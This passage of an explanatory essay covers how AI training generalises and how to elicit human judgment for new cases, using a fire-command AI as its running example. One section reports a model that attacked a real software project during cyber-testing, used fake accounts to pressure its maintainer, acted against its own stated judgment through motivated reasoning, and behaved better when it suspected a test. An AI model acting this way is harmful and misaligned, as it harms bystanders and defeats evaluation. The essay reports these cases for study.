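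### How far a lesson spreads

These experiments showed that a good lesson can generalize widely, but a developer also needs to know which other behavior it will affect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, then tested each copy in situations where two values conflicted. This showed whether training on honesty, for example, also made a model more likely to act fairly.

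Their score compares how often a model acts on the second value before and after training on the first. If that share rises, the score is the rise divided by the largest rise possible:

score = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

If a model acted fairly in 40% of the relevant cases before training and 70% afterwards, its score is the gain divided by the largest possible gain, or 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. If the share falls, the researchers divide the change by the starting share, so a fall from 40% to 30% scores −0.1 ÷ 0.4 = −0.25.

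They then tried to predict these scores before any training. One method compared the written descriptions of two values, assuming that values with similar descriptions would rise and fall together. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real scores, barely better than guessing. The best methods compared the model's internal activity when it applied each value in a particular situation, and reached 0.45. Comparing examples of behaviour also worked substantially better than comparing descriptions, even when the same program measured text similarity in both cases.

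People writing a constitution therefore can't assume that training will connect two values just because they are described in similar words. Liu and colleagues mention earlier research in which making models more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, a link few people would have guessed from a definition of empathy.

But the study doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, because Liu and colleagues trained their models on examples and preferences, without documents explaining the values. They also compared the descriptions with a simple program, and a careful human reader might do better. Explanations may influence a model that has read many of them, even though short descriptions of values are a poor guide to what examples alone will teach.

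Research on training with bad examples also suggests limits to how far the effects of training spread. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow type of bad example, such as insecure computer code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Some researchers explain this as the model taking on an evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the bad behaviour spreads more predictably.

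Researchers gave 822 ordinary prompts to models before the harmful training and measured how close each prompt was to the training examples in the models' internal representations. They then trained the models and scored how evil their answers to the same prompts were. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers. The researchers grouped prompts at similar distances and averaged their scores. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73.

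The format of the examples also mattered. One set expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers rewrote the recorder answer as code that returned the same sentence. Switching between conversation and code in this way cut the spread of bad behaviour by about half on average.

If good behaviour spreads in the same way, which the experiment didn't test, a developer might estimate in advance which situations a lesson will affect. But closeness predicts only whether the lesson will have an effect, not whether that effect will be right. The damaged skyscraper may be very close to ordinary high-rise fires in a model's internal representation. If so, a lesson from those fires would carry over strongly, and the AI would keep the crew inside.

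### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

An AI that has learned the right reasons may still fail to act on them. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations.

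In the worst run, the AI tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) says that nobody was harmed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated this run in a simulation to find out what the model would do with better information.

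1. They stopped the recorded run just before the model submitted the malicious code. As is usual in long tasks, the model's work so far was condensed into a summary for it to continue from.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a program simulating the internet.
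4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the test. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said it would harm real people, while Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

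The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is alarming, but the instruction stopped the other 22. Sixteen pieces of evidence had stopped none, although the model could work out the right answer from them when asked. In this case an explicit rule prevented far more attacks than facts that should have led to the same decision. This matters for developers who rely on an AI to derive its actions from general reasons.

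Mythos 5 often used faulty reasoning to conclude that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI that the testers had planted. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument like this one, all supporting the same conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that favours finishing the task.

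Some runs with an attack contained no reasoning about harm that could be distorted. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of these runs included any explicit thought about harming real people or systems.

To see whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six models in 8% or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models almost never tried to deliver malicious code, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

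By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so Mythos 5 probably had this kind of training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this. People can show a similar gap, like the statisticians who chose their sample sizes by intuition.

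Interviewing the fire AI is therefore a poor test. The AI might explain correctly why nobody should work above weakened steel, then leave a crew there six hours into an incident because the search was unfinished. The developer would have to run long simulated fires and check the AI's orders. It would also be sensible to include the most important prohibitions in the AI's instructions for each incident, and to let a separate system block any order that breaks them.

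### What people still contribute

People wrote few of the demonstrations in these experiments. Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice for Kutasov and colleagues, and a language model wrote OpenAI's conversations about robots and health. For Reflect-Reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote most of the examples of criticism and revision. So the AI was learning how another model applied a document to cases a model had invented.

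These methods still depend on human experience, but in a more general form than a record of someone's decisions. People wrote the constitution, chose OpenAI's fifteen traits and supplied the principles for Reflect-Reasoning. Physicians wrote the criteria for one of OpenAI's health tests. People also decided that blackmail counts as misconduct, and they wrote most of the text from which the models first learned what blackmail is.

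No manual could contain the officer's feeling that a factory roof was spongy, and a model writing examples from the manual couldn't add it. Recordings of people at work, preferably with measurements of the roof, are still the best source for teaching skills like this. Written reasons are better for teaching things that people can state, such as why a crew's lives matter more than a building.

Model-written examples can also multiply a mistake. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 to write the advice partly because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove. If a model misread one sentence of a constitution, it could repeat the misreading in thousands of examples. Because the examples would be consistent with one another, a person who checked a few might find nothing odd.

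Almost all the tests used situations that were new to the AI but familiar to people. Blackmail, sabotage and framing the innocent are old wrongs, and the people who built the tests already knew the right answers. Attacking a bystander's software is a newer offence, but still easy to recognise. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tests may depend on the same underlying tendencies as the training, such as honesty, even when the subject is different. They see this as part of what they hoped to show. As in the earlier example of the hotel dressed as a space station, the surface had changed but the structure was the same.

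The email agent facing replacement comes closest to an exception, since no person has ever been a program about to be switched off. Li and colleagues gave it reasons that people had developed for their own situation, including Buddhist thought about impermanence, and these seem to have helped. But the test measured only whether the model leaked secrets or put someone in danger. It didn't address how much weight, if any, an AI's own continuation deserves, a question people haven't settled.

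Researchers would find it hard to test a model on situations that are new to people, because a person has to grade the answers. They might be able to use a few cases from history that were new to people at the time. For example, a developer could train a model only on text written before aeroplanes, teach it the reasons for property law, and ask whether flying over a farm is trespass. The developer could then compare the answer with the one that Congress and the Supreme Court eventually gave. A good result would show that the model could extend people's reasons to a change they hadn't foreseen, at least where later generations came to agree, though those generations may have agreed on the wrong answer.

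For the cryonics facility, there is no later verdict to compare with. The fire service's manual can explain why commanders risk a crew to save a living person, and an AI might apply that reasoning well in buildings the manual's writers never imagined. But somebody has to decide whether the same reasons apply to frozen bodies before the manual can include useful guidance about them.

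## Asking people about cases they have never met

A fire service with no records of burning cryonics facilities could describe one to its commanders and ask what they would do. This is *elicitation*, which means any procedure for drawing out a person's knowledge or judgment. Unlike recording real fires, it can cover fires that have never happened. It also gives people time to think. Pilots who knew a stall was coming followed the recovery procedure better than pilots who were surprised by it, so a commander's calm answer in advance may be better than the order they would give during the fire.

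People will answer almost any question, even if they know nothing about it or have no view, so a developer who asks about a hypothetical case still has to find out how far to trust the answer.

### Asking the same question again

One test is whether people give the same answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled their details so people would be less likely to notice the repeats.

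Three of the six questions had an obvious answer, and people stuck to it at least 99% of the time. In one of the three harder questions, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years for a kidney and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years and could work more hours afterwards, but had waited only three years and was obese. The group split 53 to 47, and on average each person made their own usual choice 86% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six questions the same way every time.

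Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will contradict themselves about 24% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Asking three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of finding their usual choice from 86% to about 95%, if the lapses are independent.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the hard questions, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and when asked to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, and found that people were less consistent when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. This makes a developer's job harder, because close calls show most precisely where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

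The researchers then trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. This small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each model of a single session was trained on at most 60 answers, while the comparison between people used all their sessions. Even for an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule, models of different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

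*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in a larger experiment, in which 404 members of the public answered kidney questions over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate as people answered more questions.

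None of these people had to allocate a real kidney, and doctors who do might answer more consistently. But AI developers also collect many of their ratings from people who have no stake in the case, and they usually ask each question only once.

### Noise, learning and views formed on the spot

People change their answers for different reasons, and a developer should treat the changes differently depending on the reason.

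*Noise* is variation in a person's answers while their view stays the same. A commander may answer differently because they are tired, or because they happened to read the number of trapped people before the state of the floor. Asking several times and taking the most common answer removes most of the noise.

*Learning* means changing an answer for a reason. A commander may say on Monday that the crew should stay inside, then read about steel and say on Friday that it should withdraw. Averaging the two answers would be a mistake because the later one is better informed.

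Sometimes a person has no view on a case and forms one while reading the question. Suppose eight of ten commanders would send a crew into the cryonics facility if the question calls the bodies patients, and two of ten would if it calls them remains. If the developer uses each word equally often, the average is 50%, but a different mix would change it. The developer has to vary the wording to discover that the answers depend on it, because commanders might answer consistently whenever the question is repeated in the same words.

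Choices alone often don't show why people start deciding differently. About half the people in Keswani and colleagues' experiment relied on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, an AI should learn from their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which had happened, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

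A developer can separate the explanations for inconsistent answers more directly by planning how to repeat the question. Asking the same person again a week later, with no new information, measures noise. Asking again after giving the person a relevant fact measures learning, especially if the person can say how the fact changed their mind. Asking different people the same question in different words shows whether they are forming their views on the spot.

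A consistent answer can still be wrong. Before the World Trade Center towers collapsed on September 11, 2001, New York's fire chiefs would probably have said that a burning skyscraper stays up, no matter when they were asked or how the question was worded.

### How experts explain their own scores

Experts' accounts of their own judgments can mislead, so asking for reasons may not clarify ambiguous choices. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers edited a small language model to reproduce each expert's scores. In one version they supplied the expert's professional background, and in another they added the criteria the expert claimed to use.

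Adding the criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and raised it by 2 percentage points for the other. In the worst case, the share of scores the model got exactly right fell from about 32% to 18%. Adding the experts' explanations of particular scores still left seven of the nine matches lower than with background alone.

The experts may have been unable to put their real criteria into words. They also filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have made up justifications for decisions they no longer remembered. Or the model, which had only 8 billion parameters, may have made poor use of the extra text. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

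The experts' standards may also have shifted. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. This is weak evidence, because 37.5% could be just three scores out of eight.

Lin and colleagues' result is compatible with the experiments in which written reasons helped models generalise. In those experiments, researchers chose the reasons first, then tested whether a model followed them. The nine experts, by contrast, were explaining decisions they had already made, and a wrong explanation would make a model match their scores less closely. So a developer should treat an expert's stated reason as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts the expert's answers to other cases.

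### Interviewing people about real incidents

Psychologists who study experts at work often use *cognitive task analysis*, a family of interview methods for finding out what a skilled person notices and how they think. They rarely ask experts for their general criteria. In *Cognitive Task Analysis*, Brown, Power and Gore (2024) recommend these methods for complex, uncertain work where expertise is hard to put into words.

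The best-known of these methods is the *critical decision method*. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 while working with fire commanders, and it always starts from a real, non-routine event. Militello (1995) used it in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* to study how neonatal intensive care nurses recognise necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. Nineteen nurses each gave an interview of up to two hours.

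1. The interviewer asked the nurse for an incident in which she or he had suspected the disease and been right.
2. They drew up a timeline together and marked each point at which the nurse's view of the baby had changed.
3. The interviewer went back through the timeline and asked what the nurse had been thinking and suspecting at different points.
4. The interviewer asked for an incident in which the nurse's suspicion had been wrong, and for one in which the nurse had missed the disease.
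5. The researchers transcribed the interviews, listed the cues at each change of view and compared them across nurses.

Nursing textbooks listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late. The nurses had a more useful system. One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, made them watch more closely. If they also saw signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's colour, they usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard abdomen, meant the baby needed help immediately.

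Asking about specific incidents can help people describe what they know. Kahneman and Klein report that neonatal nurses could detect infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. When asked about particular babies, the nurses identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. Researchers then confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme around them.

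The critical decision method addresses experts' difficulty in stating what they know. There is good evidence that it brings out useful cues, but the evidence that those cues are complete is weaker, because nurses who already know a case's outcome may remember the signs that fit it. Militello did not test whether nurses who learned the new system caught the disease earlier. The method also revealed few differences between the 14 very experienced nurses and the 5 newer ones, perhaps because two years is long enough to learn the skill.

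Researchers still use the method to design training. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026) describes the design of a course that teaches nursing students to recognise sepsis. Interviews of this kind supplied realistic scenarios, and a panel of sepsis leaders agreed on what the course should cover.

Nobody can interview a commander about a fire that hasn't happened, so the method can't produce an answer for the damaged skyscraper. But it can show which cues a commander would rely on there. If commanders judge floors by whether they sag or feel spongy, an engineer can say whether unprotected steel would give either warning in time. The developer then has evidence about premise 3 for those cues before anyone enters the building.

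### Imagining that the plan has failed

A *premortem* is a way to bring out doubts about a plan before anyone carries it out. Kahneman and Klein both see promise in premortems, although Klein is generally more sceptical of formal methods than Kahneman.

1. The team describes its plan.
2. Everyone imagines that the plan has gone ahead and ended in disaster.
3. Each person takes two minutes to write down all the reasons it failed.
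4. A facilitator goes round the table collecting reasons, beginning with the leader.

A premortem is meant to reduce overconfidence and the pressure to keep quiet once a group has committed to a plan. A junior engineer who would hesitate to call the plan unsafe can list a reason it failed, because everyone has to. Kahneman and Klein justify the method with research suggesting that people think of more criticisms when they are told that an outcome is certain, but they cite no trial of premortems.

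A premortem seems well suited to catching omissions like the burning fuel at the World Trade Center. One of the designers might have thought of the fuel if told that a plane had hit a tower and the tower had fallen. But a premortem can only produce reasons that the participants can imagine, and it doesn't show how likely each reason is.

### Weighting experts by their test results

A developer who asks five engineers how long a damaged floor will hold may get five different answers. Reputation and confidence are poor guides to which engineer to believe, so *structured expert judgment* uses a test instead. In a widely used version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out. The engineers might estimate how long steel beams lasted in furnace tests they haven't seen.

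For each question, an engineer gives three figures: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated engineer should expect about 1 answer below the low figure, 9 between the low and middle figures, 9 between the middle and high figures, and 1 above the high figure. Cooke's calibration score measures how surprising an engineer's actual counts would be if the engineer were perfectly calibrated:

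score = the probability that a χ² variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in range i, and pᵢ is the share that should have fallen there (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05 for the four ranges).

| Engineer | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
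| Fairly good | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Overconfident | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | About 1 in 700,000 |

The organisers multiply this score by a measure of how narrow the engineer's ranges were, because anyone can be right by giving very wide ranges. The result is the weight the engineer's answer gets when the organisers combine the answers to the real question. The overconfident engineer in the table would get almost no weight, regardless of reputation.

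In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the method. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and checked them on the rest. Weighted answers beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure combining calibration and precision. The gain came from precision, since the weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated.

The method needs test questions that resemble the real one. An engineer who predicts furnace tests well may do worse on a whole building after an explosion has stripped off its shielding, so some uncertainty about new situations remains. The method also can't be applied directly to moral questions, such as how much risk to take for frozen bodies, because nobody has a set of correct answers to score people against.

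### Collections of worked cases

A general instruction such as "don't take excessive risks" leaves an AI to guess what counts as excessive. Worked cases make the instruction more definite by giving the facts, the answer and the reason, preferably next to a near-identical case with a different answer. For example, two cases might describe the same search on the same firm floor, except that the steel's shielding is intact in one and missing in the other. From the pair, the AI can learn that the order should depend on the shielding.

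The choice of cases matters. Lin and colleagues found that editing their model with one scored example raised its average match with the experts from 16% to 22%. The best average, after six examples, was only 25%. Some examples improved the match about three times as much as others, and an example that helped with one expert often did little for another.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how their company, Forum AI, builds automated judges of AI-written answers. The company screens experts on cases it has already scored, then interviews them about concrete answers, asking which cues they used and what would have changed their minds. Staff turn the interviews into written standards and revise these against more examples until outside experts can apply them consistently. The judge that assessed whether news answers were neutral scored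 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' consensus, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Judges built this way also matched experts' ratings of news sources more closely than leading models did without the standards.

These results come from the company that makes the judges, but they suggest how to avoid the problem with the nine experts' criteria. Forum AI's standards had to work on real examples before anyone relied on them, and the experts who set the correct answers were deliberately applying those standards. The process is less suited to questions people haven't settled. When Forum AI's experts still disagree after a larger group has discussed a case, a majority vote decides it. An AI that learned only the result of the vote would not learn that the experts had disagreed.

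### Drawing principles from people's reasons

A rater's choice between two answers usually fits several explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asked the user to rephrase the message in English. The rater preferred a longer reply that asked what the strange words meant. The rater wrote that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive, but an AI given only the choice might infer that people like detail.

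The researchers used such reasons to write a set of principles for an AI.

1. A language model rewrote each rater's reason as one or more general principles.
2. A program grouped principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarised the most typical principles in each group.
4. The researchers scored each summary by how well it predicted raters' choices, and kept the best.

They also used a similar process to draw principles from survey answers about how AI should behave in general, and scored those principles by how closely people's statements agreed. They did this because people rating everyday answers seldom mention rare dangers. Safety came up in 2.5% of the raters' reasons, compared with 10.7% of the survey answers, and fairness came up in 0.7%, compared with 11.5%.

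The final set took half its principles from each source. Of 51 people who compared it with a set inferred from ratings alone, 41 preferred it. But another 50 people, who rated the principles one at a time, found little difference between the two sets and rated the ratings-only principles slightly higher for fairness. The experiment also changed two things at once. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new set, which suggests that the survey answers account for much of the preference for it. So there is good reason to think that raters' explanations prevent misreadings like the one about the flurk, but little direct evidence of how much they improve a whole set of principles.

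The scoring in step 4 would also be a problem for a fire service, because it penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle's score is the number of choices it predicts correctly, divided by 9 plus the number it is relevant to. The extra 9 stops a principle from scoring well from a few lucky cases. A principle that applies to 100 choices and gets 75 right scores 75 ÷ 109, or 0.69. One about unprotected steel that applies to 3 choices and gets all of them right scores 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25, and would probably be dropped. A fire service would need a separate way to include principles about rare hazards, as the survey had for safety.

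### Supplying the knowledge that people lack

People may judge a new case badly only because they don't know a relevant fact. Paul Christiano proposed using an AI to find background knowledge that would help them, an idea that the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes later described under the name *imitative generalisation*.

1. The developers collect cases with known outcomes, such as past fires and furnace tests.
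2. The AI proposes notes, written so that people can understand them.
3. People judge how plausible each note is, then use it to predict the known outcomes.
4. The AI searches for the note z with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z). P(z) is how plausible people find the note, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they give to the real outcome yᵢ of case xᵢ after reading it.
5. People read the winning note and judge the new cases, and the AI learns from those judgments.

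In practice, the AI might try millions of notes, so a model that imitates people would have to make most of the judgments in steps 3 and 5.

Suppose that, according to one note, a floor is safe until it sags. According to another, hot steel weakens, and an unprotected frame can fail while the floors still look firm. With the sagging note, people typically give a probability of 0.80 to what happened in each of 100 known cases. With the steel note, they give 0.85. This raises the steel note's score relative to the sagging note's by 100 × (ln 0.85 − ln 0.80), or about 6.1 points. The steel note therefore scores higher overall even if people at first thought it 400 times less plausible.

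An AI trained directly on the 100 outcomes might also learn a good rule, or it might learn one that works only in ordinary buildings, and nobody could easily tell which it had learned. With imitative generalisation, the rule is written in words, so an engineer can check it, and people apply it to the skyscraper themselves.

The case for this method is still mostly theoretical. The notes needed for a hard problem might fill a library, and people would need help judging whether they were true. If sagging and danger always occur together in the known cases, the choice between the two notes depends entirely on how plausible people find them. A note can supply facts about steel, but the known outcomes of fires can't show whether a frozen body counts as a patient.

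### A protocol for the damaged skyscraper

Suppose the fire service wants to know whether a crew should keep searching an upper floor when the steel may have lost its shielding. The methods above could work together as follows.

1. **Find the cases to ask about.** Commanders, structural engineers and firefighters hold a premortem on the AI's usual orders for high-rise fires. The facilitator tells them that a floor collapsed and killed a crew. If someone writes "the shielding had come off", the developer has a case.
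2. **Find the cues.** An interviewer uses the critical decision method to ask commanders about real high-rise fires, including ones where they misjudged a floor. Engineers then say which of the commanders' cues would fail if the steel were bare.
3. **Record first reactions.** Each commander, working alone, sees the smoke, the layout and the state of the floor, with the missing shielding as one detail among many. The commander has 30 seconds to give an order, then explains what prompted it.
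4. **Ask engineers for analysis.** Engineers who have taken a calibration test estimate how long the floor will hold, using written calculations, and other engineers check their work.
5. **Ask about acceptable risk.** Commanders and firefighters take the chance of collapse as given and say at what point they would withdraw the crew.
6. **Show people the result.** The commanders see the engineers' estimate next to their own limits. They may revise their orders, and they explain any change.
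7. **Ask again.** The developer repeats steps 5 and 6 on other days, with the cases in a different order and in different words.

Each group answers only the questions it is qualified to answer. Commanders have no experience of bare steel, so the protocol doesn't rely on their estimates of when it will fail. Engineers have no special authority on how much danger a crew should face. Firefighters take part in step 5 because they would be on the floor themselves.

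The AI should learn from the first reactions without copying them. If nine of ten commanders keep the crew inside at first, but all ten withdraw it after seeing the engineers' estimate, the AI can learn that a skilled person's first impression is wrong in this case. For a question closer to the commanders' practice, such as how long the search will take, the quick answer may be as good as a considered one.

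The developer should vary one fact at a time. If a commander's order changes when the floor sags but not when the shielding is missing, the commander is relying on the familiar cue. The developer should also vary the number of people trapped, the chance of collapse, and details that should make no difference, such as the name of the building. Most people have little feel for the difference between 5% and 10%, so it may be clearer to say that 1 crew in 20, or 1 in 10, would be lost.

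Suppose one commander continues the search at a 1% or 5% chance of collapse, withdraws at 20% or 40%, and gives different answers on different days at 10%. The commander's limit is then around 10%. One engineer estimates a 50% chance that the floor will fail within the 30 minutes the search would take, and another estimates 10%. If their results on the calibration test give the first engineer three times the weight of the second, the combined estimate is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%, which is far above the commander's limit, so the crew should come out.

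The AI's record of this case should include the commander's limit, both engineers' estimates and calculations, the first and final orders, the reasons for any change, and the exact wording of each question. If engineers later find that such floors hold for longer than they thought, the developer can replace the 40% figure without asking the commanders again how much risk they accept.

Each part of the record also needs a mark that shows what supports it.

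| Mark | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | People with a good record at this task agree, and nobody has found a reason for their cues to fail here | The search will take 30 minutes |
| Calculated | Someone has checked the calculation and tested the method on known cases | A 40% chance of collapse within 30 minutes |
| Settled preference | People give the same answer on different days and in response to different wordings | Withdraw at a 20% chance of collapse |
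| Close call | A person's answer changes from day to day without new information | What to do at a 10% chance |
| Unsettled | The answer depends on the wording, or people who agree on the facts still disagree | How much risk to take for frozen bodies |
| Unsupported | The answer meets none of these standards | A commander's feeling that bare steel will hold |

An order can depend on parts with different marks, and it is only as well supported as the weakest part it depends on. The order to withdraw doesn't depend on the close call at 10%, because the chance of collapse is well above that. If the combined estimate had been 12%, the order would have depended on the close call, and the AI should have recorded that.

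Nobody has tested this combination of methods. It would take weeks of experts' time for one type of fire, so the fire service could use it only for cases where a mistake would do great damage. It would also miss any hazard that nobody thought of in step 1. An AI could help there by listing every assumption behind its usual orders, including that the steel has its shielding, and asking what would happen if each were false.

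At the cryonics facility, the protocol would give a clear estimate of the danger to the crew and a very wide range for the chance of revival. Step 7 might also show that commanders set different limits when the bodies are called "remains" instead of "patients". Asking more commanders would measure that effect more precisely, but it wouldn't show which description is right. The city could still choose a policy, perhaps after consulting the facility's customers and the firefighters' union, and the AI could follow it. The record should then identify the policy as the city's choice, so that the AI doesn't mistake it for commanders' knowledge of frozen bodies and extend it to other cases.

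## When an AI should ask or hold back

An AI might not need to extend human values to new cases at all. If it could recognise a case that its training doesn't cover, it could hand the decision to a person or wait, which is called *deferral*. The fire AI would direct crews at ordinary fires and call a commander to the damaged skyscraper. The conclusion of the three-premise argument could then be true but do little harm, because the AI would never act on its own guess in cases its training doesn't cover.

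Two groups of researchers have proved that an AI can learn from a person this way, ask less and less often, and stay almost as safe as that person. Both proofs rely on assumptions that may not hold in new situations.

### Asking when explanations disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a copier for a world that never resets, where one bad mistake can't be undone by starting again. It works like this:

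1. The AI has a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, each with a probability. It updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts.
2. It ranks the hypotheses and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those above it. The developer sets α, a small number.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives, and takes the action with that probability.
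4. These lowest figures usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the AI asks, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

The crew-safety and sagging-floor rewards are two hypotheses about fire commanders. They make the same predictions for every recorded fire, so the records can't change their probabilities. Suppose the AI gives the sagging-floor hypothesis a probability of 90% and the crew-safety hypothesis 10%, and α is 0.01. With only two hypotheses, the less likely one counts if its probability is at least α, or 1%.

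| | Ordinary fire, firm floor | Damaged skyscraper, firm floor |
|---|---|---|
| Sagging-floor hypothesis | Stay 95%, withdraw 5% | Stay 95%, withdraw 5% |
| Crew-safety hypothesis | Stay 95%, withdraw 5% | Stay 5%, withdraw 95% |
| Lowest figures | Stay 95%, withdraw 5% | Stay 5%, withdraw 5% |
| Chance that the AI asks | 0% | 90% |

Suppose the AI asks at the skyscraper, and a commander who knows about the steel orders the crew out. The probability of the sagging-floor hypothesis falls from 90% to 32%. After two more answers like this, it is about 0.1%, so the AI drops the hypothesis and stops asking.

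If the commander instead trusts the firm floor and orders the crew to stay, the probability of the crew-safety hypothesis falls from 10% to 0.6%. That is below the threshold, so the AI stops asking after one wrong answer and usually keeps later crews inside. It has learned correctly by its own standard, which is to do what the commander would do.

Cohen and his colleagues proved that the AI has a probability of at least 1 − α/w of never discarding the true hypothesis, where w is the probability the AI gave that hypothesis at the start. If the crew-safety hypothesis is true, this minimum is 1 − 0.01/0.1, or 90%. As long as the AI keeps the true hypothesis, the proof also limits how likely the AI is to cause any event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The limit approaches zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does, but much more slowly.

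The AI also asks less often over time. If you cube its chance of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is at most A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12), where A is the number of possible actions. For the two fire orders, that is 2 × 1,000,000 × 252, or about 500 million, so the bound doesn't limit questions in the first 500 million orders. The method did much better than this bound guarantees in a simulation of a travel agency with three clients, who would leave if their restaurant recommendations didn't suit them. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the AI asked an average of 487 times per run and no client left.

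The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is on the AI's list, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. For example, if every hypothesis on the fire AI's list were about smoke and sagging floors, they would all imply that the crew should stay in the skyscraper, so no disagreement would prompt the AI to ask.

### Asking when a case is unlike earlier ones

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied mistakes that nobody can repair. They score an AI by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An AI with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each fire has only a 37% chance of avoiding it across 1,000 fires (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

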